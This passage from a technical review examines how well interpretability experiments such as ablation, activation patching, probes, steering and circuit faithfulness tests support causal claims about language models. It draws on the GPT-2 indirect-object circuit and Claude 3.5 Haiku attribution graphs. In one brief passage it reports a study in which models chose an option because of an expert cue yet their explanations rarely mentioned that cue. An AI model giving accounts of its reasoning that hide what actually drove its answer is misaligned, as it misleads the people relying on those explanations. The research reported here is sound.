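| Induction | Detects the repetition by a second route | Matches and copies patterns in repeated random text |
| S-inhibition | Turns the name movers away from "John" | Patching these heads makes the name movers attend more to "John" |
| Name mover | Copies "Mary" to the output | Average attention of 0.59 to the correct name |
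| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to | Writes against that name |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing | Takes over after researchers ablate them |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the route from one head to a chosen destination. They then ran further experiments on what each head does. For the name movers, they passed names through the head's weights and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name appeared there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This result would be surprising if the heads did not copy names.

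Another pair of experiments tested whether the early heads pass on the identity of the repeated name or its position. When the researchers patched in outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they patched in outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position, the drop was less than 8% as large. The experiments were useful because the two accounts predicted different results.

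Ablating all the name movers at once reduced performance by only 5%, because other heads took over. The name movers did supply the answer in the intact model, so this ablation was not a hoop test of the hypothesis that they supply it.

The discovery of backup heads led Wang and colleagues to test the circuit as a whole. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only circuit $C$ is left working, and $F(M)$ the figure for the whole model. They set three criteria:

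- Faithfulness requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small.
- Completeness requires $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ to be small for every set of components $K$ in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should still match after both lose the same parts.
- Minimality requires that, for every component $v$, there is some set $K$ for which $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large. Each part should matter at least when certain others are missing.

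The completeness criterion is meant to catch redundancy. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one has a perfectly faithful circuit that explains only half of the mechanism. Removing that circuit reveals the omission, because the model still produces the answer.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. In the minimality test, every component had some effect, though for some it was as little as 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit is not complete by the paper's own definition. Random sets of components and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps, but when the researchers deliberately searched for damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

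They also built a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers, among others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. A good faithfulness score is therefore no reason to prefer the full circuit to one they consider naive. Removing random sets of heads and whole classes of heads did distinguish the two circuits, but the deliberate search found similarly large gaps in both.

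Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to make a prediction. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. After they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. Other accounts in which the model counts or compares names would probably predict the same result.

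"Interpretability in the Wild" reports several gaps in its explanation. It doesn't explain the MLPs, although the model fails at the task without those after the first layer. It omits some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. A first look at GPT-2 Medium suggested that the larger model's behaviour is more complicated. The paper compares its study to work on model organisms in biology, where close study of one species leads to discoveries about others.

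The circuit has since become a standard example, and other researchers have re-tested it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as its test bed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main parts but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic, when Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

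### Explaining one answer to one prompt

By 2025 researchers were applying circuit analysis to commercial models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released the previous October. Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from a particular prompt to a particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method in detail. It has four main steps:

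1. Researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of features that are easier to interpret than neurons. The version for Haiku had 30 million of them.
2. For the chosen prompt, they keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add error terms to cover whatever the substitute gets wrong.
3. They calculate how strongly the active features affect each other and the output, then discard the parts that contribute little.
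4. They label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related features by hand.

The resulting graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a source of hypotheses about Haiku. They test these hypotheses by suppressing or activating groups of features in Haiku itself.

In one example, the researchers prompted Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku answered "Austin", but it could have memorised that answer from a similar sentence without any intermediate step. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features in Haiku weakened the Texas features and led it to name other state capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had identified from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".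 This result is hard to explain if Haiku only recalled a memorised sentence. Memorisation may still have played a part, and the researchers think a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

In another case the researchers abandoned their first hypothesis, which was that Haiku improvises its rhymes, choosing a word only at the end of the line. But when Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Steering these features changed the final word only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the substitute model may have missed such features, or Haiku may have written without planning.

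Some interventions did not really test the hypothesis. To suppress features, Lindsey and colleagues held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guaranteed that direct effects before that layer would agree with the graph. This agreement would occur whether or not the hypothesis was true, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for the hypothesis. They recognise the problem and give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

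"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples are successes, "undoubtedly a biased sample", and even those capture a small fraction of what happens in the model. The paper calls them existence proofs. One sound example is enough to show that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, even if many other graphs were unreadable, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

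Selection could still mislead if researchers kept whichever graphs fit a plausible explanation, because some could fit by chance. To guard against this, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, and tried to run the validation experiments only after choosing which cases to study.

### The defence of qualitative evidence

Much of this work depends on someone looking at images, weights or graphs and recognising a pattern. Olah and Jermyn, two Anthropic researchers, defended this practice in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), arguing that interpretability is too young to rely mainly on numbers. They were partly defending their own methods, since both worked on the Haiku study and Olah also worked on the curve and induction-head studies.

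Their first complaint is about summary statistics. Very different datasets can share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation, as Anscombe's quartet shows. In interpretability, they say, researchers often define a metric, assume that it tracks the property they care about, and then measure it precisely. Their own team found that a new way of training sparse autoencoders looked promising on summary statistics, and realized that the statistics were misleading only after inspecting the features. The faithfulness scores for the indirect-object circuits illustrate the same danger, because the smaller circuit had the better score.

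They also argue that testing one hypothesis against another works only when researchers know which hypotheses to consider. A nineteenth-century physicist listing possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear fusion. Process tracing has the same problem. A likelihood ratio compares explanations that somebody has already thought of, so a finding can strongly favour the better of two wrong ones. Looking without a fixed list can help. In the rhyming couplet case, researchers expected improvisation but saw signs of planning in the graph.

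But open-ended looking makes it easy to see things that are not there. Olah and Jermyn guard against this by looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so intricate that it cannot be noise or a product of the measuring instrument. Their example is Robert Hooke's drawings of the cells he saw under a microscope. Even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first, selecting among them could not have produced cells by accident. Olah and Jermyn think the weights connecting curve detectors pass the same test.

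They also warn about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision. Some of these maps look richly structured, but most of the structure comes from the image. A striking pattern is therefore evidence about the network only if it could not have come from the input or another source.

The signal of structure can rule out chance and, with care, artefacts, but it helps much less in choosing between two accounts of what the structure does. Olah and Jermyn accept that the interpretation of the curve detectors is open to argument, even though "there's clearly something there". An experiment with angles was needed to settle whether those neurons respond to curves or to any shape with the right orientation.

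### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined how papers connect findings like these to causal conclusions. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which the evidence would rule out every cause except the claimed one. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching: the circuit includes every causal route, patching does not activate a normally inactive parallel route, and the chosen metric reflects the behaviour of interest. They want authors to state such assumptions openly.

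An audit of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods, all coded by one person, found that none had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers used a validation metric, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separating the metric from the assumptions, and three did so partly. The two that kept the metric and the assumptions separate were both critiques of existing methods.

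Two people then independently coded 30 papers, using only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. They found no dedicated section in any paper. Between 19 and 26 papers used a validation metric instead of stating assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

Agreement between the coders was poor on some questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for the use of validation metrics and 0.26 for the disclosure of assumptions. Lin and Liu read the 0.26 as support for their view, since papers that stated their assumptions clearly would have been easier to code. It could equally mean the coding rules were vague.

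The zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it seems. Coders can rarely tell from an abstract whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so they would probably have found none even if several papers had one. The ten-paper audit is better evidence because it involved searching the main texts, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately. Their sample can show that the omission occurs in prominent work using several different methods, but not how common it is. Even a random sample of ten would leave that uncertain. If 26% of all papers had such a section, about one in twenty random samples of ten would contain none.

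Of the four landmark studies, only the indirect-object paper is among the ten that Lin and Liu audited, and they seem to judge it too harshly. They record no falsifiability test and say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel routes. But Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers to look for duplicates, found heads that took over, devised a completeness criterion because of them, and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of that criterion. Their results therefore show that the circuit does not include every route. The criticism of their reporting still stands, because they did not present completeness as an assumption on which their causal claim depended.

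## What do ablation, patching and other standard experiments show?

Process tracers usually have only the evidence an event left behind. Circuit researchers can rerun a network as often as they like, change one internal value and record everything that follows. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) describes this situation as "almost the opposite" of most causal analysis. Researchers know every parameter exactly and can read every variable at once, but the parameters have no obvious meaning. An intervention can therefore establish with unusual certainty that changing a value changes the output, but explaining the change still takes an argument about what else could have produced it.

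Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate several claims that such arguments tend to conflate. Suppose an attention head is thought to copy the name "Mary" to the end of a sentence. The head's output may contain information about the name without later components using it. If changing the head alters the answer, the head is causally relevant, but this doesn't establish its causal role, meaning the operation it performs. In Hu and colleagues' example from neuroscience, suddenly silencing a brain region stops a zebra finch from singing properly, yet a finch with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect reveals little about what the region itself does.

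### Top-activating examples and attention patterns

If a feature represents a concept, the inputs that activate it most strongly should contain that concept. Failing this hoop test casts serious doubt on the interpretation, but passing is only weak support, because the feature could be responding to something that accompanies the concept. Examining only these inputs also cannot reveal instances of the concept that the feature misses. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to check for such misses separately.

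Results can also depend on the choice of texts. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a refusal feature that researchers identified from chat-formatted text. It failed to generalize when the same model processed ordinary web text.

An attention pattern can rule out a claim more firmly, because the architecture guarantees that a head which puts no weight on "Mary" is not bringing information directly from that position. An earlier head could still have moved the information elsewhere first. A pattern that fits the claim is again only weak evidence for it. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the name movers and negative name movers both attend to names but have opposite effects on the output.

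Lee and colleagues report the criticism that attention maps often serve as descriptive aids rather than testable claims. The criticism is fair when a researcher displays a map and then interprets it, but a prediction made beforehand about where a head must attend is a hoop test.

### Probes

A probe should be able to recover any variable that the model represents in an accessible form, but it may also recover variables that the model never uses. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy did not reflect how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

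A successful probe is therefore only straw-in-the-wind evidence that a model uses a variable. A failed probe is more informative if the claim specifies how the variable is encoded. When a well-trained linear probe can't recover the variable, that is strong evidence against the hypothesis that it lies along a direction in those activations, though the model could still encode it nonlinearly.

### Ablation

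Ablation can serve as a hoop test only if removing an important component damages the output. McGrath and colleagues examined this assumption in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that called for factual knowledge. They compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers ablate the layer and later layers adjust. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

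When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they called the hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the preferred answer also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

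McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why an ablation that changes nothing is ambiguous. Let $u$ be the input, let a component normally set $x = u$, and let the output be

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

In the case called erasure, a later component outputs $f = -x$, which cancels the first component's contribution $x$, so $y$ is always 0. In self-repair, $f = 0$ while $x = u$, but setting $x$ to 0 makes a backup supply the missing value, $f = u$, so $y$ is always $u$. In both cases, ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged, as it would if the component did nothing.

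Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models also compensate when a single head is ablated, across a million tokens of ordinary training text. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The compensation varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

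Part of the compensation for removing a head comes from rescaling and doesn't require another component to take over the head's function. A transformer rescales its final vector according to the vector's size before computing logits. Removing a head tends to shrink this vector, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect accounts for up to 30% of the compensation.

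A null result from ablation therefore doesn't rule out a head's importance, as a failed hoop test would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ablation has little effect on 30% of important heads and 95% of unimportant ones. A null result would then divide the odds that a head is important by only about 3. To rule the head out, the researcher would first have to show that nothing else in the network could compensate for its loss.

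A large effect supports causal relevance, but it may instead arise because ablation can create combinations of activations that no input would produce, to which later components may respond erratically. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the rescaling fixed. They think the search for circuits can still partly work despite these problems, because a few components matter far more than the rest and can usually be identified even when their measured effect is reduced. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

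Recent work suggests that layers also counteract each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured what each layer adds to the residual stream as models process normal text. In five of seven model families, layers partly reversed what the previous layer had added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions, which is 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about −0.2. This pattern emerged during training. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

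So ablating a layer in these models also removes whatever the next layer would have corrected. A feature that researchers read from one layer may also be partly gone by the next. GPT-2 is one of the two model families without this pattern, so work on the field's most studied circuit, which is in GPT-2, did not reveal it.

### Activation patching

When two runs differ only in one patched value, a large change in the output is nearly conclusive evidence that this value can affect the answer. It is much weaker evidence about the component's role, because a head that computes a signal and a head that merely relays it can have the same patching effect. A small effect doesn't rule out a component's involvement, since other components may carry the same information.

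The results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda tested two methods on questions such as where the Eiffel Tower is. They either replaced the landmark with a different one or added random noise to the vectors for its tokens. Earlier researchers had used noise to argue that models recall facts mainly in their early and middle MLPs. With noise, the effect of patching MLPs in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16. That peak was two to five times as high as the one with replacement, which barely stood out.

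On the indirect-object task, the two methods picked out different sets of heads under every metric Zhang and Nanda used. Noise made one of the duplicate token heads appear to harm performance, although earlier evidence showed that it helps. Noise largely removed the head's usual attention to the earlier occurrence of the name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that its mechanisms cannot handle.

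Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words in the prompt rather than adding noise, because replacement produces another normal prompt. In some arithmetic tasks replacement also gave the sharper peak, but they don't dismiss every result obtained with noise. They prefer the logit difference to probability, because probability can miss components that lower the score of the right answer. Lan and colleagues advise patching with several sets of prompts and reporting how much the outcome varies.

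### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers have often edited a model at a particular location to check whether it stores a fact there. If patching identifies a layer, and changing that layer's weights changes the model's answer, the edit seems to confirm that the layer stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts that the model GPT-J completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of patching that uses noise, and then used ROME, which edits one MLP's weights, to make the model give a chosen false answer.

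At layer 6, where ROME normally operates on this model, stronger tracing effects were associated with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible change on average, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The low correlation there would be weak evidence by itself, but Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, models and data sets. ROME also scored above 96% in layers other than the last. An edit was almost as likely to succeed in a layer that tracing did not favour, so the likelihood ratio of a successful edit is close to 1. A successful edit therefore cannot confirm that tracing found the right place,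 although it may have.

### Patching a single direction

Because many features are directions in activation space, researchers also patch a single direction and leave the rest of a component's activation unchanged. They often find the direction with distributed alignment search, which optimizes it so that patching it produces the desired change in output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can produce this change through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

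Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. From an input $x$ it computes three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the signal. To patch from a run with hidden values $h'$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher computes

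$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two values, changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. We would expect the same output from patching the real signal, but here the third value never changed. Instead, the patch used the variation in the first value to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

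Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, where they looked for the signal that records which of two names came first. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

| What they patched | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
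| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the corresponding part | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that normally has no effect on the output. The direction in the residual stream did not have this problem. Makelov and colleagues also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit. An edit could therefore succeed through a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact, which would help explain what Hase and colleagues found.

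Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the check can also reject a good direction. In the copying network, the true signal's direction is $(0,0,1)$. Removing its ineffective part leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and patching from 5 into 1 along this vector gives only 1.8.

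This counterexample depends on scaling. The shortened vector has a length of about 0.45, and rescaling it to 1, as the patching formula assumes, gives an output of 5. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes the check too, because a network with a single output is too simple for the check to separate the two directions. Wu and colleagues' general point still holds, because real activations vary partly in ways that have no effect through later weights, and a good direction may lose some of its effect when researchers remove that part.

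Wu and colleagues also think the MLP result was too weak to count as a discovery. Patching the direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in just 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same function, so a consistent shift matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. On a second task, recalling facts, Wu and colleagues object that each search used a single pair of facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

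Both papers give reasons why successful patching alone doesn't show that the model uses a direction. The search selects directions for their effect, so some effect is likely even if the model doesn't use the direction. Requiring success on new examples, comparing the direction with the whole component and checking for ineffective parts all make the test harder to pass by accident.

### Running the circuit alone

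If a circuit contains everything that matters for a task, it should reproduce the model's behaviour when researchers ablate the rest of the model. How hard this hoop test is to pass depends on the procedure the researcher chooses. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

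Miller and colleagues then varied the procedure for testing the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described this circuit in terms of specific connections, but the original test ablated whole heads outside it and found that it retained 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the logit difference in favor of the correct name was larger in the circuit than in the full model. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position in the sentence instead of only those the circuit specified.

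The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives a score of 100%, because both averages are 2.5. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real data, too, Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they scored each prompt before averaging. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors that cancel out.

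Some of these choices have a right answer, such as testing connections when the claim is about connections. Others change what the experiment tests. Replacing activations with zeros removes even the information that the next word should be a name, while replacing them with averages from similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what distinguishes one sentence from another. Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation helps define the task. In two tiny networks built to run known programs, automatic methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the researchers used the same type of ablation to define it and to search for it.

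A very high score can also signal failure, which a researcher who checks only for a minimum score would miss. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit whose logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's. According to the paper, the circuit probably lacks many features that reduce the logit difference.

### Steering and reading the weights

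Researchers steer a model by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, then check whether the expected behaviour appears. Lee and colleagues point out that steering one feature often changes several behaviours, and that the same intervention may work on one input but fail on a similar one. Different features can also produce the same change. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often requires extreme amplification because the next layer partly reverses the change to the activations. Amplification that strong is more likely to change the output whatever the direction represents.

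For these reasons, steering usually provides only straw-in-the-wind evidence, but a specific prediction can make that evidence much stronger. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California features, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. Many interventions could have stopped the model from answering Austin, but few would have made it answer Sacramento, so the result is close to smoking-gun evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state.

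One advantage of reading the weights is that researchers know them exactly. If the weights cannot perform the operation that a hypothesis assigns to a head, the hypothesis fails a strong hoop test. Passing shows that the head can perform the operation, but it may not do so on the task. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text, but in the indirect-object task the name movers do this instead. The backup heads' weights alone would not reveal this difference.

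### Controls for a specific rival

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes pairing each positive result with a control that could reproduce it without the claimed mechanism. If a few components account for an effect, researchers should compare them with other components of the same kind, in the same layers, that are equally important in general. If patching in an activation changes the output, they should also patch in one that carries a different value of the variable. If a direction recovers a variable, they should fit another direction to scrambled labels and see whether it has the same effect.

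Eftekharizadeh tried this in a study of models' explanations of their own answers. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the cue. Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence that it still influenced the computation behind the explanation.

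In the most promising case, a direction recovered the cue accurately ($R^2 = 0.95$) and had a larger effect than a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named. A fourth model passed one of the tests, though the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts. When a control fails, Eftekharizadeh calls the result "not established", since the cue could act through an untested route.

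Experiments on networks improve on process tracing most clearly through controls like these. Fairfield and Charman ask researchers to imagine how surprising their evidence would be if a rival explanation were true. A matched control lets researchers measure part of the answer. But it tests only the rival it imitates, and researchers still have to think of that rival. With only the random direction as a control, they would have accepted a largely spurious result.

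None of these papers classifies its experiments by the four tests of process tracing, so the classification below is the author's own. It describes typical uses, and a more specific prediction or a better control can change how an experiment is classified.

| Experiment | What the mechanism predicts | What could produce the result without it | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | The strongest examples contain the concept | Something that accompanies the concept | Hoop |
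| Attention pattern | The head attends to the position it draws on | A head with a different role attends there too | Hoop, for direct transfer of information |
| Probe | A classifier recovers the variable | The information is present but unused | Straw-in-the-wind for use; hoop for a linear representation |
| Ablation | The output gets worse | Unnatural activations disrupt later components | Weak smoking gun for causal relevance; straw-in-the-wind for role |
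| Patching a whole component | The output moves towards the other run's answer | The component only relays a signal, or the corruption disrupts the model | Smoking gun for causal relevance; straw-in-the-wind for role |
| Editing a located fact | An edit at that location changes the fact | Edits work in most layers | Almost no evidence of location |
| Patching a direction found by search | The output changes as the feature would change it | A dormant route, or overfitting | Straw-in-the-wind without further checks |
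| Running the circuit alone | The circuit matches the full model | A favourable ablation, errors that cancel, or another circuit that does equally well | Hoop, with a difficulty that depends on the procedure |
| Steering | The predicted behaviour appears | A strong push in many directions would do it | Straw-in-the-wind; smoking gun if the predicted output is specific and otherwise unlikely |
| Reading the weights | The weights can perform the operation | The network has the ability but does not use it on this task | Hoop |

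## How are rival explanations of a circuit ruled out?

A matched control can test a rival explanation only if someone has already described it. Fairfield and Charman advise against comparing the favoured explanation with the bare claim that it is false, because that claim makes no definite prediction. In their glove example, the claim that the glove's owner, A, is innocent covers both the possibility that the ex-spouse, who could have planted the glove, is guilty and the possibility that a stranger is.

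With only those two other suspects, the probability of finding the glove if A is innocent is an average:

$$P(\text{glove}\mid\text{not }A)=w\,P(\text{glove}\mid\text{ex-spouse})+(1-w)\,P(\text{glove}\mid\text{stranger})$$

Here $w$ is the probability that the ex-spouse did it, given that A did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the glove would turn up with probability 0.5 if either A or the ex-spouse were guilty, and 0.01 if the stranger were. The likelihood ratio in favour of A's guilt is 1 against the ex-spouse and 50 against the stranger. Against "not A" it is about 2 if the other suspects are equally likely, and about 8.5 if the stranger is nine times as likely as the ex-spouse. Only the ratio against "not A" depends on how likely the investigator already thought each of the other suspects was to be guilty.

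The hypothesis "this head does not copy the name" also covers more than one explanation. The head might relay a name that an earlier head copied, or it might carry only the name's position.

### Rivals that can both be true

Explanations of a circuit often overlap, unlike murder suspects, of whom usually only one is guilty. In a 2019 addendum to his article on process tracing, Collier credits Zaks (2017) with showing that rival explanations can be coincident, congruent or inclusive as well as mutually exclusive. The circuit examples in the table are original to this report.

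| Relation | How the explanations are related | Example from a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | At most one is true | A head computes a signal itself, or it only relays another head's signal |
| Coincident | Both can be true, side by side | Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches "Austin" by way of Texas, and also by a memorised shortcut |
| Congruent | Both are true and work together | One head records which token came before, and an induction head uses that record to continue a pattern |
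| Inclusive | One extends the other | Name movers supply the answer, or name movers supply it and backup heads take over when they are missing |

Evidence for one explanation counts against another only if the two compete. Showing that Haiku represents "Texas" before it answers "Austin" does not rule out that it also uses the shortcut.

Zaks proposed special rules of probability for overlapping hypotheses. For two congruent hypotheses and a clue $K$, one of these rules is

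$$P(K\mid H_1\text{ and }H_2)=1-\bigl(1-P(K\mid H_1)\bigr)\bigl(1-P(K\mid H_2)\bigr)$$

If each hypothesis gives the clue a probability of 0.5, the two together give it 0.75. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, show that this leads to a contradiction when $H_2$ contains $H_1$, because "both are true" then means the same as "$H_2$ is true", and the probability should still be 0.5. They say that the ordinary rules of probability can handle overlapping hypotheses, but awkwardly, and that it is easier to reword the hypotheses until only one can be true.

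Fairfield and Charman illustrate the rewording with presidents who violated a mandate for protectionist policies. A president might have done so to serve the voters' real interests or to profit from the free-market policies that followed, and quite possibly for both reasons. They turn these motives into five hypotheses: predominantly the voters' interests, both but mostly the voters' interests, both about equally, both but mostly profit, and predominantly profit. These hypotheses are mutually exclusive, though they admit that someone still has to define where "mostly" ends and "predominantly" begins.

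Circuit researchers can often distinguish between rival explanations by measurement. For example, experiments that altered position and name separately in the indirect-object circuit favour the explanation that the circuit relies mostly on position over the explanation that it relies on both about equally.

Shares are less useful when components compensate for each other, because ablating them one at a time can make each seem to contribute nothing. Researchers then have to specify how the components combine under each hypothesis. Bennett and colleagues ask the same of political scientists who say that greed and grievance "both matter" in causing rebellions. The two might contribute independently, or greedy leaders might need aggrieved followers to exploit, and these hypotheses predict different evidence.

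### Two algorithms for one small network

The best-documented dispute about rival circuits concerns networks trained to multiply permutations, which are rearrangements of objects. Multiplying two permutations means finding the single rearrangement that has the same effect as carrying out both in succession. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form a group called $S_5$. Each network has one hidden layer and is trained to take any two of these permutations and output their product.

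Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every permutation $a$, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. On their account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ for the two inputs.
2. It multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$.
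3. It scores each candidate answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$.

If $c$ is correct, the matrix in the last step is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

Chughtai and colleagues had four lines of evidence from their main network, which had learned two representations. The sign representation records only whether a permutation is even or odd, and the standard representation uses 4×4 matrices. The traces for the two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits. The weights that encode inputs and outputs came almost entirely from these representations. The researchers could recover the product's matrices, $\rho(ab)$, nearly exactly from the hidden layer. When they removed the part of the hidden layer corresponding to the product's standard matrix,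 the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, well above the 4.8 of random guessing. They found similar patterns for seven groups and two architectures.

The matrices of the product accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons assigned to the standard representation, which weakens what looks like a strong case. Most of the rest came from the two inputs separately. The account also did not explain in detail how the hidden layer could multiply 4×4 matrices when its neurons only add two numbers and replace negative results with zero.

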